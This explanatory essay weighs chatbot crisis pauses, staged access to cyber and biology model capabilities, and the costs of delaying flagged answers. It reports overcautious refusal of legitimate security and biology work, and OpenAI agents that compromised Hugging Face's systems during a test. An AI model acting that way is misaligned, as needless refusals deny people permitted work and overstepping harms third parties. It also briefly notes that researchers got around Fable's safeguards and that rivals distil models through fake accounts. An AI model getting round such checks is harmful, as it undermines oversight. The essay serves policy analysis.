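OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, its system for alerting a friend or relative, on 7 May 2026. Parents of teenagers could already receive an alert if a linked account showed signs of acute distress, and Trusted Contact extends this idea to adults. The person a user nominates has a week to accept the invitation, and the feature is inactive until they accept. When ChatGPT warns a user that it may alert the contact, it also suggests ways to start a conversation with that person, so the user has a chance to explain things in their own words before the reviewers finish.

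Trusted Contact brings in another person, as AB 1988 tried to do, but OpenAI does not describe it as stopping the conversation. OpenAI aims to complete reviews within an hour, while the bill set no target for them. The contact may still be asleep when the alert arrives.

OpenAI's announcement gave no figures for how many people had named a contact or what happened after an alert. Useful figures would include how long the slowest reviews take and how many contacts get in touch with the user the same night. OpenAI admits that an alert may not reflect exactly what someone is going through.

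The user can remove the contact at any time, including during a crisis. OpenAI could close this loophole by delaying removals by a day, much as Apple delays password changes. The delay would be dangerous for someone whose contact had become abusive, so a reviewer would need to be able to approve an immediate removal.

ChatGPT may also suggest a break after extended use. OpenAI presents this as a way to help people stay in control of their time, and users can ignore the suggestion. As with other software warnings, people will probably pay less attention to these suggestions the more often they see them.

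Other companies have gone further with young users. The committee's analysis of SB 1119 notes that Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, announced a ban on users under 18 and introduced notices about time spent. Meta's controls let parents set daily time limits on its chatbots.

China's internet regulator proposed a more demanding rule in December 2025. Companies that offer human-like chatbots would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user expressed an intention to attempt suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation. Providing trained staff at all hours is expensive, but the user would have someone to talk to instead of being cut off.

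### When silence leaves someone alone

A mandatory pause makes sense if a conversation is doing harm, but some conversations may be helping. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3 per cent of young adults who used a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot. But if even some of them were right, interrupting their conversations could have been dangerous.

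Some users who lose access to a chatbot may have nobody else to talk to. ITIF notes that chatbots are available when a lonely teenager can't reach a friend or relative, and that more than half of rural America has a shortage of mental health professionals. A 988 counsellor is also available at night, but some people will not call. A user who finally describes their suicidal thoughts to a chatbot and immediately loses the conversation may take it as proof that nobody wants to hear about them. The pause could have felt like a punishment even though AB 1988 would have forbidden companies to call it one.

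People might also learn to hide what they feel because of the pause. After the first warning under the April version, a user would have known that another honest sentence could end the conversation and lead to a stranger reading it. Some would have welcomed this, but others would have kept talking about their sleep or their job and left out the most important fact. The chatbot would then have had less reason to be careful, and the company would have been less likely to notice a crisis.

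CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that the bill's human review and reporting requirements would create privacy risks for people discussing sensitive subjects. It also warned that the bill could cover speech unrelated to a crisis, and that fixed wording might keep companies from adopting better clinical practice later. CCIA has an obvious interest in lighter regulation, but the privacy concern is reasonable, because even a company that never pauses a conversation has to analyse intimate messages to detect a crisis.

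Reviewers could easily fall behind as well. Using OpenAI's figures, Fraser and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT has more than a million suicide-related conversations a week. Reviewing a million a week at ten minutes each would require more than 4,000 full-time staff. AB 1988 would have covered only California, and only people who made a second statement, so the actual workload would have been far smaller. But a surge in conversations after a celebrity's suicide could still have left many people waiting without a reply.

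A user who doesn't want to wait can open another chatbot in seconds. Switching may be harmless if the second chatbot is as careful as the first. If it has weaker safeguards or agrees with whatever the user believes, the pause will have made the situation worse, just as limiting one painkiller would if people switched to a deadlier one. A law that covered every company in a state would reduce this problem, except with models that people run on their own computers.

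Whether to stop a conversation therefore depends on how often the chatbot makes things worse. Let *q* be the share of crisis conversations in which it does, *h* the average harm in those conversations, and *b* the average benefit in the rest. Stopping all of them does more good than harm only if

q × h > (1 − q) × b

Suppose a harmful conversation does ten times as much damage as a helpful one does good. Stopping every crisis conversation is worthwhile only if *q*, the share that are harmful, is more than one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. The threshold would be lower if the pause led many people to call a counsellor, and higher if it drove many to worse chatbots. Companies have the conversation records, so they are in the best position to estimate *q*. As chatbots get better at handling a crisis, *q* should fall, and the case for stopping these conversations will weaken.

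The lawsuits over chatbot-linked deaths mostly allege that a chatbot encouraged someone, validated their plans or discouraged them from seeking help. In a conversation like that, stopping immediately would be far better than continuing a sympathetic chat until morning. This is a reason to monitor the chatbot's messages as well as the user's. AB 1988 would have triggered a pause based only on the user's statements, regardless of how well the chatbot was responding.

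### Keeping the conversation open

An assistant can withhold dangerous information while still replying to the user. Suppose a user spends an hour describing a breakup, then asks a question about the medicines in the bathroom cabinet that a worried parent might also ask. The assistant could respond immediately about the breakup, ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide, and suggest giving the medicines to someone else for the night. It would withhold only the part of the answer that could help someone harm themselves.

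Asking users directly about suicide is probably not risky. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies in which researchers asked people about suicide, and none found that asking significantly increased suicidal thoughts. Those studies did not involve chatbots, and an assistant would still need to respond well if the user said yes.

The assistant should never hold back emergency help, such as how to reach an ambulance or a poisons centre. When it holds back other information, it should say so, for example with "I'm not going to go into that tonight, but I'd like to keep talking", rather than pretend not to know the answer.

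The assistant should release a held answer only if the user asks again, and only after reviewing the rest of the conversation. Automatic delivery at a set time, such as eight in the morning, would give a person in crisis a time to wait for. If a user clearly asks for help with suicide, the assistant should refuse to give instructions rather than hold them for later, because waiting would not make them safe to give.

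This design has weaknesses. A determined user can split a dangerous question into several innocent ones, so the assistant has to consider the whole conversation instead of each message alone. It also has to stay careful for hours, and ChatGPT's safeguards have been less reliable in long conversations. One solution is to transfer the conversation to a more careful model as soon as a crisis appears. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would send some sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before they reply. The user would wait a little longer for each message but would not lose the conversation.

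Anthropic made a similar judgement in August 2025, when it gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations but directed them not to use it when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

### What the user has during the wait

The four designs differ most in what they leave the user with.

| Design | What the user has during the wait | What ends it | Where it fits best |
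|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause | A message and a helpline link | A timer | Someone willing to call a helpline or a friend |
| Pause until review | The same, with no known end unless the company sets one | A moderator's decision | A chatbot that is making things worse, or a threat against another person |
| Held answer | The rest of the conversation | A check, or the user asking again later | A distressed person with an ambiguous question |
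| Session limit | Nothing from that company's chatbot, except any crisis support it keeps open | A new session or the next day | A child who chats for hours out of habit |

A company could combine these safeguards. When a user first seems to be in crisis, the assistant would hold back dangerous details and keep talking while a reviewer read the conversation. The company would stop the assistant only if it was encouraging harm or the user was using it to prepare an attack on someone. Even then, it would be better to connect a suicidal user to a counsellor before stopping the assistant.

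A fixed pause is the easiest of the four to implement, because it needs no reviewers and a company can add it in an afternoon. That may be why the first version of AB 1988 included one. It is also the least useful for someone who is alone and won't call a helpline. A company that uses one could at least let the user choose between the pause and a conversation limited to finding support.

Session limits need a gentler ending than a timer that cuts a child off mid-sentence. A notice ten minutes before the end would give a child time to finish the conversation or mention something they had been putting off. If the child revealed a crisis, the company could keep a short conversation open until the child had reached a parent or a helpline, provided regulators accepted this as part of the crisis support Adam's Law requires.

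## Staged access to cyber and biological capabilities

An overnight wait does little to stop someone who has been planning a cyberattack for weeks. A delay helps against planned misuse only if other people use the time to guard against it. The AI company can find out who the user is and what the work is for. It can also compare a request with the user's earlier ones, since a dangerous project may be split into many questions that each look harmless. Meanwhile, software maintainers can fix vulnerabilities before attackers get the same tools.

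AI companies now gain this time mainly through staged access. OpenAI launched its programme for security work in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and Anthropic had one by May. The need has grown since. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model was the first it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

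### The model everyone gets

A staged scheme starts with a restricted version for the public. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only approved users get Mythos. Fable users can search software for flaws, but if they ask for an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in), an automated detector sends the request to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models. The same happens with requests for professional research in the life sciences.

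Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, so Anthropic's test results provide a rare measure of how much the restrictions reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent. Most of the gap probably comes from tasks that the safeguards sent to a weaker model. The loss would be smaller for a programmer whose work never resembles hacking and much larger for a security tester.

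OpenAI screens requests with detectors outside the model and separately trains the model to refuse some of them. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access that OpenAI created in August 2026, one for each safeguard. Daybreak Blue removes the outside screening for approved defenders. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained to refuse less.

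OpenAI tested how often each version would carry out advanced requests, such as finding a way around a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them, the same model with Blue access completed 2 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent. Users who need this kind of work done therefore generally need Red access. Blue is still useful for reviewing code or investigating break-ins, which the test did not cover.

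### Applying and waiting

Anthropic has three levels of access for security work, Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, and asks for more evidence at each successive level. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own testers must show that it runs a real security programme, name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show that the team is competent, for example with professional certificates or public research. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

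This checking accounts for most of the delay. Early in October 2026, Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days. It has since set separate targets for the two lower levels, but reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than planned because of high demand. Sensibly, applicants who already qualify for a lower level get it while Anthropic reviews the rest of their application. For the highest level, Anthropic and the US government examine each organisation together.

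In biology, OpenAI accepts applications only from organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their link to the organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf. The research must also fit the institution's mission. This test is useful and easy to apply, and should admit a vaccine institute that wants help with vaccines but not a property company that wants the same help. OpenAI has a separate specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, for organisations that do beneficial research, have good safety oversight and can restrict access to approved staff.

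| Programme | Who can apply | Target wait | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Two days | Malware analysis, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer | Authorised attacks on systems, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | None | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
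| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | None stated | General models with fewer cyber safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | None stated | Specialised cyber models |
| OpenAI, biology access | Organisations | None stated | General models for approved biology research |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations | None stated | A specialised life sciences model |
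| Anthropic, life sciences programme | Life sciences professionals, starting with a first group | None stated | Mythos models with safeguards suited to research |

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI was then expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In describing their programmes, neither company gives the number of applicants it turns down or of approved users who later misuse their access. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge how well the vetting works.

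### Monitoring and withdrawal

Approval lets a user do more but doesn't remove every limit. Anthropic welcomes work to fight ransomware, for example, but blocks its development whatever the user's status, according to a September approval letter reproduced by Fintable (2026). Approval also covers only the organisation's own systems, so a security firm that wants to use Claude on a client's network has to apply again, which takes about a week.

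Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in its programme to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time. OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend an organisation without a refund, and the organisation must report suspected misuse or a compromised account within 24 hours.

Monitoring can catch possible misuse that an application form can't. For example, if a bank's testers have permission to attack its payment system, and three weeks later one of them starts asking about a hospital's network, each question would be normal for a tester, but together they no longer fit the approved purpose. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Graham Helton, who works in security, compares this kind of monitoring to how banks learn a customer's usual activity to spot anything unusual. Helton questions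 whether the aim is safety or legal protection for Anthropic, though it could easily be both.

OpenAI has also made its detectors better at using context from several conversations. It has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk. This is less severe than a ban and may not affect the user's other work, but a legitimate user may not know why the answers have become less helpful.

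The way someone uses an AI assistant can justify suspicion without revealing their intent. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse included five cases of researchers doing worrying biological work with Claude. The company banned accounts. The researchers had hidden their location and the purpose of their work, but Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that Anthropic doesn't know whether they were trying to make a weapon. Some may have been ordinary scientists in a country where Claude isn't available. The five cases are also little evidence of how common such misuse is, because nobody can count the researchers who hid it better.

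### Letting defenders go first

Anthropic used the limited release of Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. In Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software used the model to look for flaws in their own code. Most hospitals and schools did not take part, but they benefit when a participant fixes software they use. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a later expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

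The model found flaws faster than people could fix them. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an Anthropic update from 22 May, reported that partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. But the results were much weaker for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75, or about one in seven.

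Anthropic explained that most of the reports were recent, that finders by convention give maintainers 90 days before making a flaw public, and that some fixes go unannounced. But it also admitted that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Finding flaws faster improves safety only once someone writes the patch and users install it.

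In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep some details secret until most users have installed the patch, because publishing a flaw earlier would help attackers. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of findings after five months and agreed that AI is valuable for discovering flaws, but it found many discrepancies in the data. For instance, the list had received only two bulk updates, and its dates did not match the days on which findings appeared there. The delay probably made some important software safer, but outsiders cannot yet calculate by how much.

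### Researchers who get weaker answers

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, knowing this would affect many legitimate users. It explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it built a more precise detector. Launching then was a reasonable choice for programmers, who could use Fable immediately, though it disadvantaged biologists.

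An update in August cut these switches by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. Patients can now ask Fable about their lab results, and doctors can get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. These subjects are hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A detector given only the venom work could easily misclassify it as an attempt to make a poison.

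Many security researchers have also met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Even some approved researchers complained to OpenAI of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, the predecessor of GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57 per cent of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test.

A refusal can delay work considerably. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber needed less than a day for work that older models had failed to solve in weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose to publish this endorsement, so it may be an unusually good case. If it is even roughly typical, a researcher waiting for approval loses far more time than the few seconds a software warning takes.

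Frustrated customers can also leave. Joseph Perla, whose company directs users' requests to different AI models, said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. Anthropic replied in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that it had started conservatively and would improve. It has since reduced cyber interventions in its coding tool by about 60 per cent per session. OpenAI also warned that Astra's checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

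### People without an institution

Institutions are often easier for a company to verify than individuals. They have registration numbers, websites and reputations to lose, and they can discipline their staff. Anthropic therefore lets individuals apply only for Defense Access. A student learning to test systems at home can use Claude to analyse malware after paying for a plan and showing a passport, but can't get permission to develop exploits. A small testing firm that has neither a recognised accreditation nor a recent public credit for finding a flaw needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. A new one-person firm may have the right skills but meet neither requirement.

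Two cases show how uneven the results can be. A newsletter from AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. It concludes that early approvals favoured people with published work tied to a particular organisation. The other researcher, who works for a large company, wanted to use OpenAI's programme for personal research. In a forum post called *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, they complained that OpenAI rejected them even though they had passed its identity check, and that support staff could not escalate the case. Anthropic had verified the same person instantly. The researcher suspected a software fault, but was still left without access.

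Biologists without an institution have fewer options. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, but it offers special access only to select institutions. A university can get access for its students, because OpenAI's approved uses include supervised scientific education, but an amateur or a scientist between jobs has nobody to apply for them. At Anthropic, rare disease research projects that its biology detectors might block could be eligible for an exemption.

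Researchers outside the United States often wait longer because of where they live. OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind to American customers in April 2026 and to eligible organisations elsewhere in September, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Mythos 5.1 also went to American organisations first. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over its access. This may be a fair concern about a laboratory in a country with a secret weapons programme, but the laboratory can do nothing to remove it.

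Nationality is also hard to check quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell who was foreign in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. The government was worried because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic later trained a detector that blocked this method in more than 99 per cent of cases, which addressed the problem far more directly than checking nationality could.

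A better system would let more people vouch for an applicant. Anthropic already does something like this in its discounted plan for scientists, where the head of a laboratory at a university or non-profit institution proves their identity and then adds other researchers. A professional association could do the same for independent testers, or a teacher for a class. The person who vouches would need to have something to lose, such as their own access, or people would soon start vouching for friends as a favour.

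### Appeals

A researcher whom Anthropic rejects can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. An approved user whose work is still blocked can send the details through a form for staff to review. OpenAI asks such users to contact support with the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task, according to *Trusted Access for Cyber*. When OpenAI can't admit an organisation to GPT-Rosalind, it tells the organisation that it may become eligible later.

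These appeals all go to the company that made the decision. An independent appeal would be slow and might expose how the detectors work, so it makes more sense for someone who loses access for months than for a tester who is blocked for an afternoon. At a minimum, the company could name the requirement that the applicant failed, promise a human answer by a certain date and publish how often appeals succeed. A high success rate would suggest that the first check is too strict.

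### What identity checks miss

Vetting establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. Approved accounts are also more valuable to thieves than ordinary ones because they provide abilities that the public can't get. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individuals in Daybreak to use a physical security key. Anthropic requires some digital access keys to expire within seven days, so that a stolen one soon stops working. From 15 December, it will also tighten the rules for Defense Access. The companies could also borrow Apple's idea and impose an hour's wait when an approved account first signs in from a new device. Real users would rarely notice the delay, and it would give them time to report a theft.

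Trusted insiders are harder to stop because everything they submit is true. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before any trial. A scientist in his position would probably pass every check in these programmes. OpenAI therefore requires organisations in its biology programme to give staff ways to report misconduct, regularly review who has access, and put a named person in charge of monitoring insider threats. Colleagues may notice changes in behaviour that a company could not detect from a user's requests.

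Checks on users also don't prevent a model from exceeding its instructions. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI now monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it automatically, even when the user is fully approved.

### How open-weight models limit the head start

Staged access restricts a dangerous capability only until an open-weight model acquires it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without approval or monitoring. Users can also retrain it to refuse less, and the developer can't withdraw it. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months.

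The time left over for a particular defender is roughly

spare time = L − A − R

where *L* is the lag before an open-weight model catches up, *A* is the time the defender waits for access, and *R* is the time needed to find the flaws, fix them and get users to install the fixes. Suppose the lag is 30 weeks. A large software company with immediate access might need four weeks to find its serious flaws, two to patch them and eight for most customers to update. It would finish with 16 weeks to spare. A volunteer project that got access after 14 weeks, and whose maintainers then needed six extra weeks to clear a backlog, would finish four weeks too late.

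Slow approval itself harms security because it uses up the defenders' head start. Companies should first approve the maintainers of widely used software, including volunteers with no registered business. Funding more maintainers might help more than a longer delay, since patching was the slowest step in Glasswing.

Rivals can also shorten the lag through distillation, which means collecting a model's answers, sometimes through thousands of fake accounts, and using them to train another model. Anthropic has made this harder in Fable 5.1 by blocking a common method for new accounts. Identity checks help too, because faking thousands of passports is much harder than creating thousands of email addresses.

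Once open-weight models can help with a particular attack, restricting the same help in a closed model protects fewer people. The restriction still has some value, because large open-weight models need expensive hardware and a company can detect and ban attackers who use its closed model for convenience. But it burdens legitimate users as much as before. Companies should therefore review each restriction as open-weight models improve, and lift those that mainly hold back defenders.

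A lead of a few months helps defenders less in biology than in software. Mozilla can send users a new version of its browser in days, whereas OpenAI says a drug takes 10 to 15 years on average to go from the discovery of its target to US approval. OpenAI sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for trusted developers building biodefence tools, and some of these tools, such as software for detecting outbreaks, might be ready in time. A new treatment almost certainly would not be, so staged access in biology has to rely much more on denying access to people who might misuse the model.

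## What delaying AI answers would save and cost

Staged access mainly addresses planned misuse. When a user may be in a hot state, a company could instead delay the answer to a flagged request by an hour or two. This prevents harm only if the detector flags the request, the user is acting on impulse, and the impulse passes before the wait ends. The user must also need the answer to do the harm and not find it elsewhere. Multiplying rough probabilities for these conditions gives an estimate of how often a delay could prevent harm.

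### A worked example

The calculation needs two formulas:

harms averted = N × b × d × i × f × s × m

legitimate requests delayed = N × (1 − b) × e

*N* is the number of requests, *b* is the base rate and *e* is the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the detector flags. The table explains the other letters. Its numbers are illustrative and start from 1,000,000 requests. Each share applies only to the people left after the row above.

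| Condition | Illustrative share | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The person would go on to harm themselves or someone else (*b*) | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| The detector flags the request (*d*) | 80% | 80 |
| The person is acting on impulse (*i*) | 50% | 40 |
| The intent fades during the wait (*f*) | 63% | 25 |
| The person doesn't get the answer elsewhere (*s*) | 30% | 7.6 |
| The answer would have mattered (*m*) | 20% | 1.5 |

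The delay prevents about 1.5 of the 100 harms. The detector misses 20 people, and another 40 have planned ahead and wait. About 15 still want to cause harm when the wait ends, 18 find the answer somewhere else, and 6 didn't need the answer.

If the detector also flags 1 per cent of harmless requests, the company delays about 10,000 of them, or 6,600 for each harm averted. That is in the same range as the earlier estimate of 9,200 delayed gun purchases for each death averted.

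The detector catches four in five of the people at risk, but only 80 of the 10,080 requests it flags, or 0.8 per cent, come from them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. For half of the flagged requests in the example to come from people at risk, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 12,500.

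### Changing the assumptions

| Assumption | Harms averted | Legitimate requests delayed | Delays per harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.5 | 10,000 | 6,600 |
| 95% find the answer elsewhere | 0.25 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Base rate of 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 10,000 | 66,000 |
| More sensitive detector: 95% detected, 5% false positives | 1.8 | 50,000 | 28,000 |
| More precise detector: 0.05% false positives | 1.5 | 500 | 330 |

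The formula multiplies many guesses, so small errors compound quickly. If each of the last four shares is half as large as assumed, the company averts one-sixteenth as many harms, and the number of delays per harm averted rises to about 106,000.

Making the detector more sensitive is not always worth the extra delays. In the fourth row, the company delays another 40,000 legitimate requests and averts only 0.3 more harms, which is about 140,000 delays for each additional harm averted.

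The formula also assumes that the delay harms nobody. Suppose the delay leaves 2 per cent of the 80 detected people gravely worse off, for instance by turning an attempt they would have survived into a fatal one. That is 1.6 people, slightly more than the 1.5 whom the delay protects, which cancels the benefit. The risk is realistic because some users have confided in nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, parents and best friend.

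### How long to wait

The 63 per cent in the example comes from the model used earlier for suicidal states, written here for a wait and an impulse of any length:

f = 1 − e^(−T/τ)

In this formula, *T* is the length of the wait, τ (tau) is the average length of an impulse, and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If the wait is as long as the average impulse, 63 per cent of impulses end before the wait does. The next table again assumes that impulses last two hours on average and keeps the example's other numbers.

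| Wait | Impulses that fade | Harms averted | Total hours legitimate users wait | Hours per harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8% | 0.2 | 1,700 | 8,700 |
| 1 hour | 39% | 0.9 | 10,000 | 10,600 |
| 2 hours | 63% | 1.5 | 20,000 | 13,200 |
| 4 hours | 86% | 2.1 | 40,000 | 19,300 |
| 8 hours | 98% | 2.4 | 80,000 | 34,000 |
| 24 hours | Nearly 100% | 2.4 | 240,000 | 100,000 |

Each extra hour of waiting averts only about 61 per cent as many harms as the hour before it, because fewer impulses are left to fade. Legitimate users, however, lose the same amount of time with every extra hour. Extending the wait from 8 hours to 24 would make them wait a combined 3.6 million hours or so, more than 400 years, for each additional harm averted.

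If every harm is a death valued at $13.7 million, the figure used earlier for gun laws, the best wait in this example is about ten hours when an hour's delay costs a legitimate user $10. When it costs $100, the best wait is between five and six hours. A tenfold increase in cost only roughly halves the best wait because the benefit of waiting longer falls off steeply, so a company doesn't need to know exactly what its users' time is worth.

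Real impulses vary in length much more than a single average suggests. If half of them last 30 minutes on average and the other half last a day on average, a two-hour wait outlasts 53 per cent of all impulses and an eight-hour wait only 64 per cent. Long waits would then help less than the table shows.

The harm from each hour of delay also varies. An answer is useless to a student if it arrives after the exam, while a novelist who was about to go to bed may not notice an eight-hour delay.

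### How many people are at risk

The closest published figures to a base rate for suicide come from OpenAI, which estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that about 0.05 per cent of messages, or 500 in every million, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

Signs of suicidal thinking are far more common than suicide. About 49,000 people in the United States died by suicide in 2023, a figure cited as background in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026). That is roughly 0.3 per 100,000 people a week, while OpenAI's first estimate amounts to 150 per 100,000 users. ChatGPT's users are not a cross-section of Americans, and many more people attempt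 suicide than die, but neither fact fully explains a 500-fold gap.

The example's base rate is therefore probably too high for suicide. At that rate, 100 of the 500 messages would come from people who go on to harm themselves. If the true number is closer to ten, the base rate is 1 in 100,000, as in the third row of the table of assumptions.

A better detector can solve only part of this problem. Suppose it flags all 500 messages with signs of suicidal thinking and nothing else. If ten of the people who sent them go on to harm themselves, its precision is still only 2 per cent. The other 490 messages come from people who are thinking about suicide but will get through it, and their messages may look no different from those of the ten. They are false positives only in the sense that they won't come to harm, and they still need a good reply. Given the example's other proportions, delaying replies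 to all ten people at risk would avert only about 0.19 harms, so the delay would do more damage than it prevented if it gravely harmed even one of the other 490.

No comparable estimate exists for users who want to attack a former partner or a colleague. A company could count threats, but most people who write "I could kill him" after an argument don't mean it.

### How often detectors are wrong

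Published error rates range from far below the example's 1 per cent to far above it. Anthropic reports one of the lowest for a system that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version made Claude refuse an additional 0.38 per cent of harmless queries. A later version, described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, refused 0.05 per cent during a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

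Anthropic achieved this with two stages. A detector that needs very little compute screens every exchange using signals from inside Claude, and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful detector instead of refusing them. The first stage can therefore make many mistakes without users noticing. At a false positive rate of 0.05 per cent, the example's company would delay only 330 legitimate requests per harm averted, with a precision of about 14 per cent.

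Suicidal crises and threats may always be harder to detect than instructions for a nerve agent, because those instructions contain recognisable chemistry and an ambiguous question about a medicine has no comparable clue.

Crisis detection works best when the danger is obvious. In Anthropic's tests, three Claude models from late 2025 responded appropriately to clearly dangerous messages about suicide or self-harm at least 98.6 per cent of the time. They refused no more than 0.075 per cent of benign requests on the subject. In longer conversations, which included less clear-cut cases, two of the models responded appropriately 86 and 78 per cent of the time.

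The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found a similar pattern in four studies that compared chatbots' judgements with clinical standards. The chatbots were adequate at the extremes of risk but failed at intermediate levels. An early version of ChatGPT badly underestimated high-risk cases, while GPT-4o erred the other way in one study, recommending hospital for every veteran. Those models are old, and newer ones are probably better. Another review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, describes research in which chatbots sometimes offered crisis resources to people at lower risk but missed more obvious danger.

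A delay matters most for ambiguous requests, since an assistant should refuse a plain request for help with suicide and immediately answer a plain request for statistics. The example's detection rate of 80 per cent may be too optimistic for ambiguous requests. Real systems also miss cases that sound serious in hindsight. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers one such failure.

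### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Researchers study false positives with over-refusal benchmarks, collections of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models on several of these benchmarks in August 2026. The models refused 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of the requests in XSTest, an older benchmark, but 15.2 to 45.2 per cent in the harder FalseReject.

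These rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, since most people never ask anything that sounds like a threat. They are a better guide for people whose work regularly involves alarming subjects. A company that reports only its average false positive rate can therefore be accurate and still mislead a toxicologist about how many false positives to expect.

Some refusals come from a detector rather than the AI model, and Jordan recorded these separately. A company needs the same distinction to fix the problem, because retraining the model won't help a user the detector has blocked.

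When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken triggers, and one session can contain dozens of requests. Even so, it suggests that a company in a hurry to release a model may accept many more interruptions than 1 in 100.

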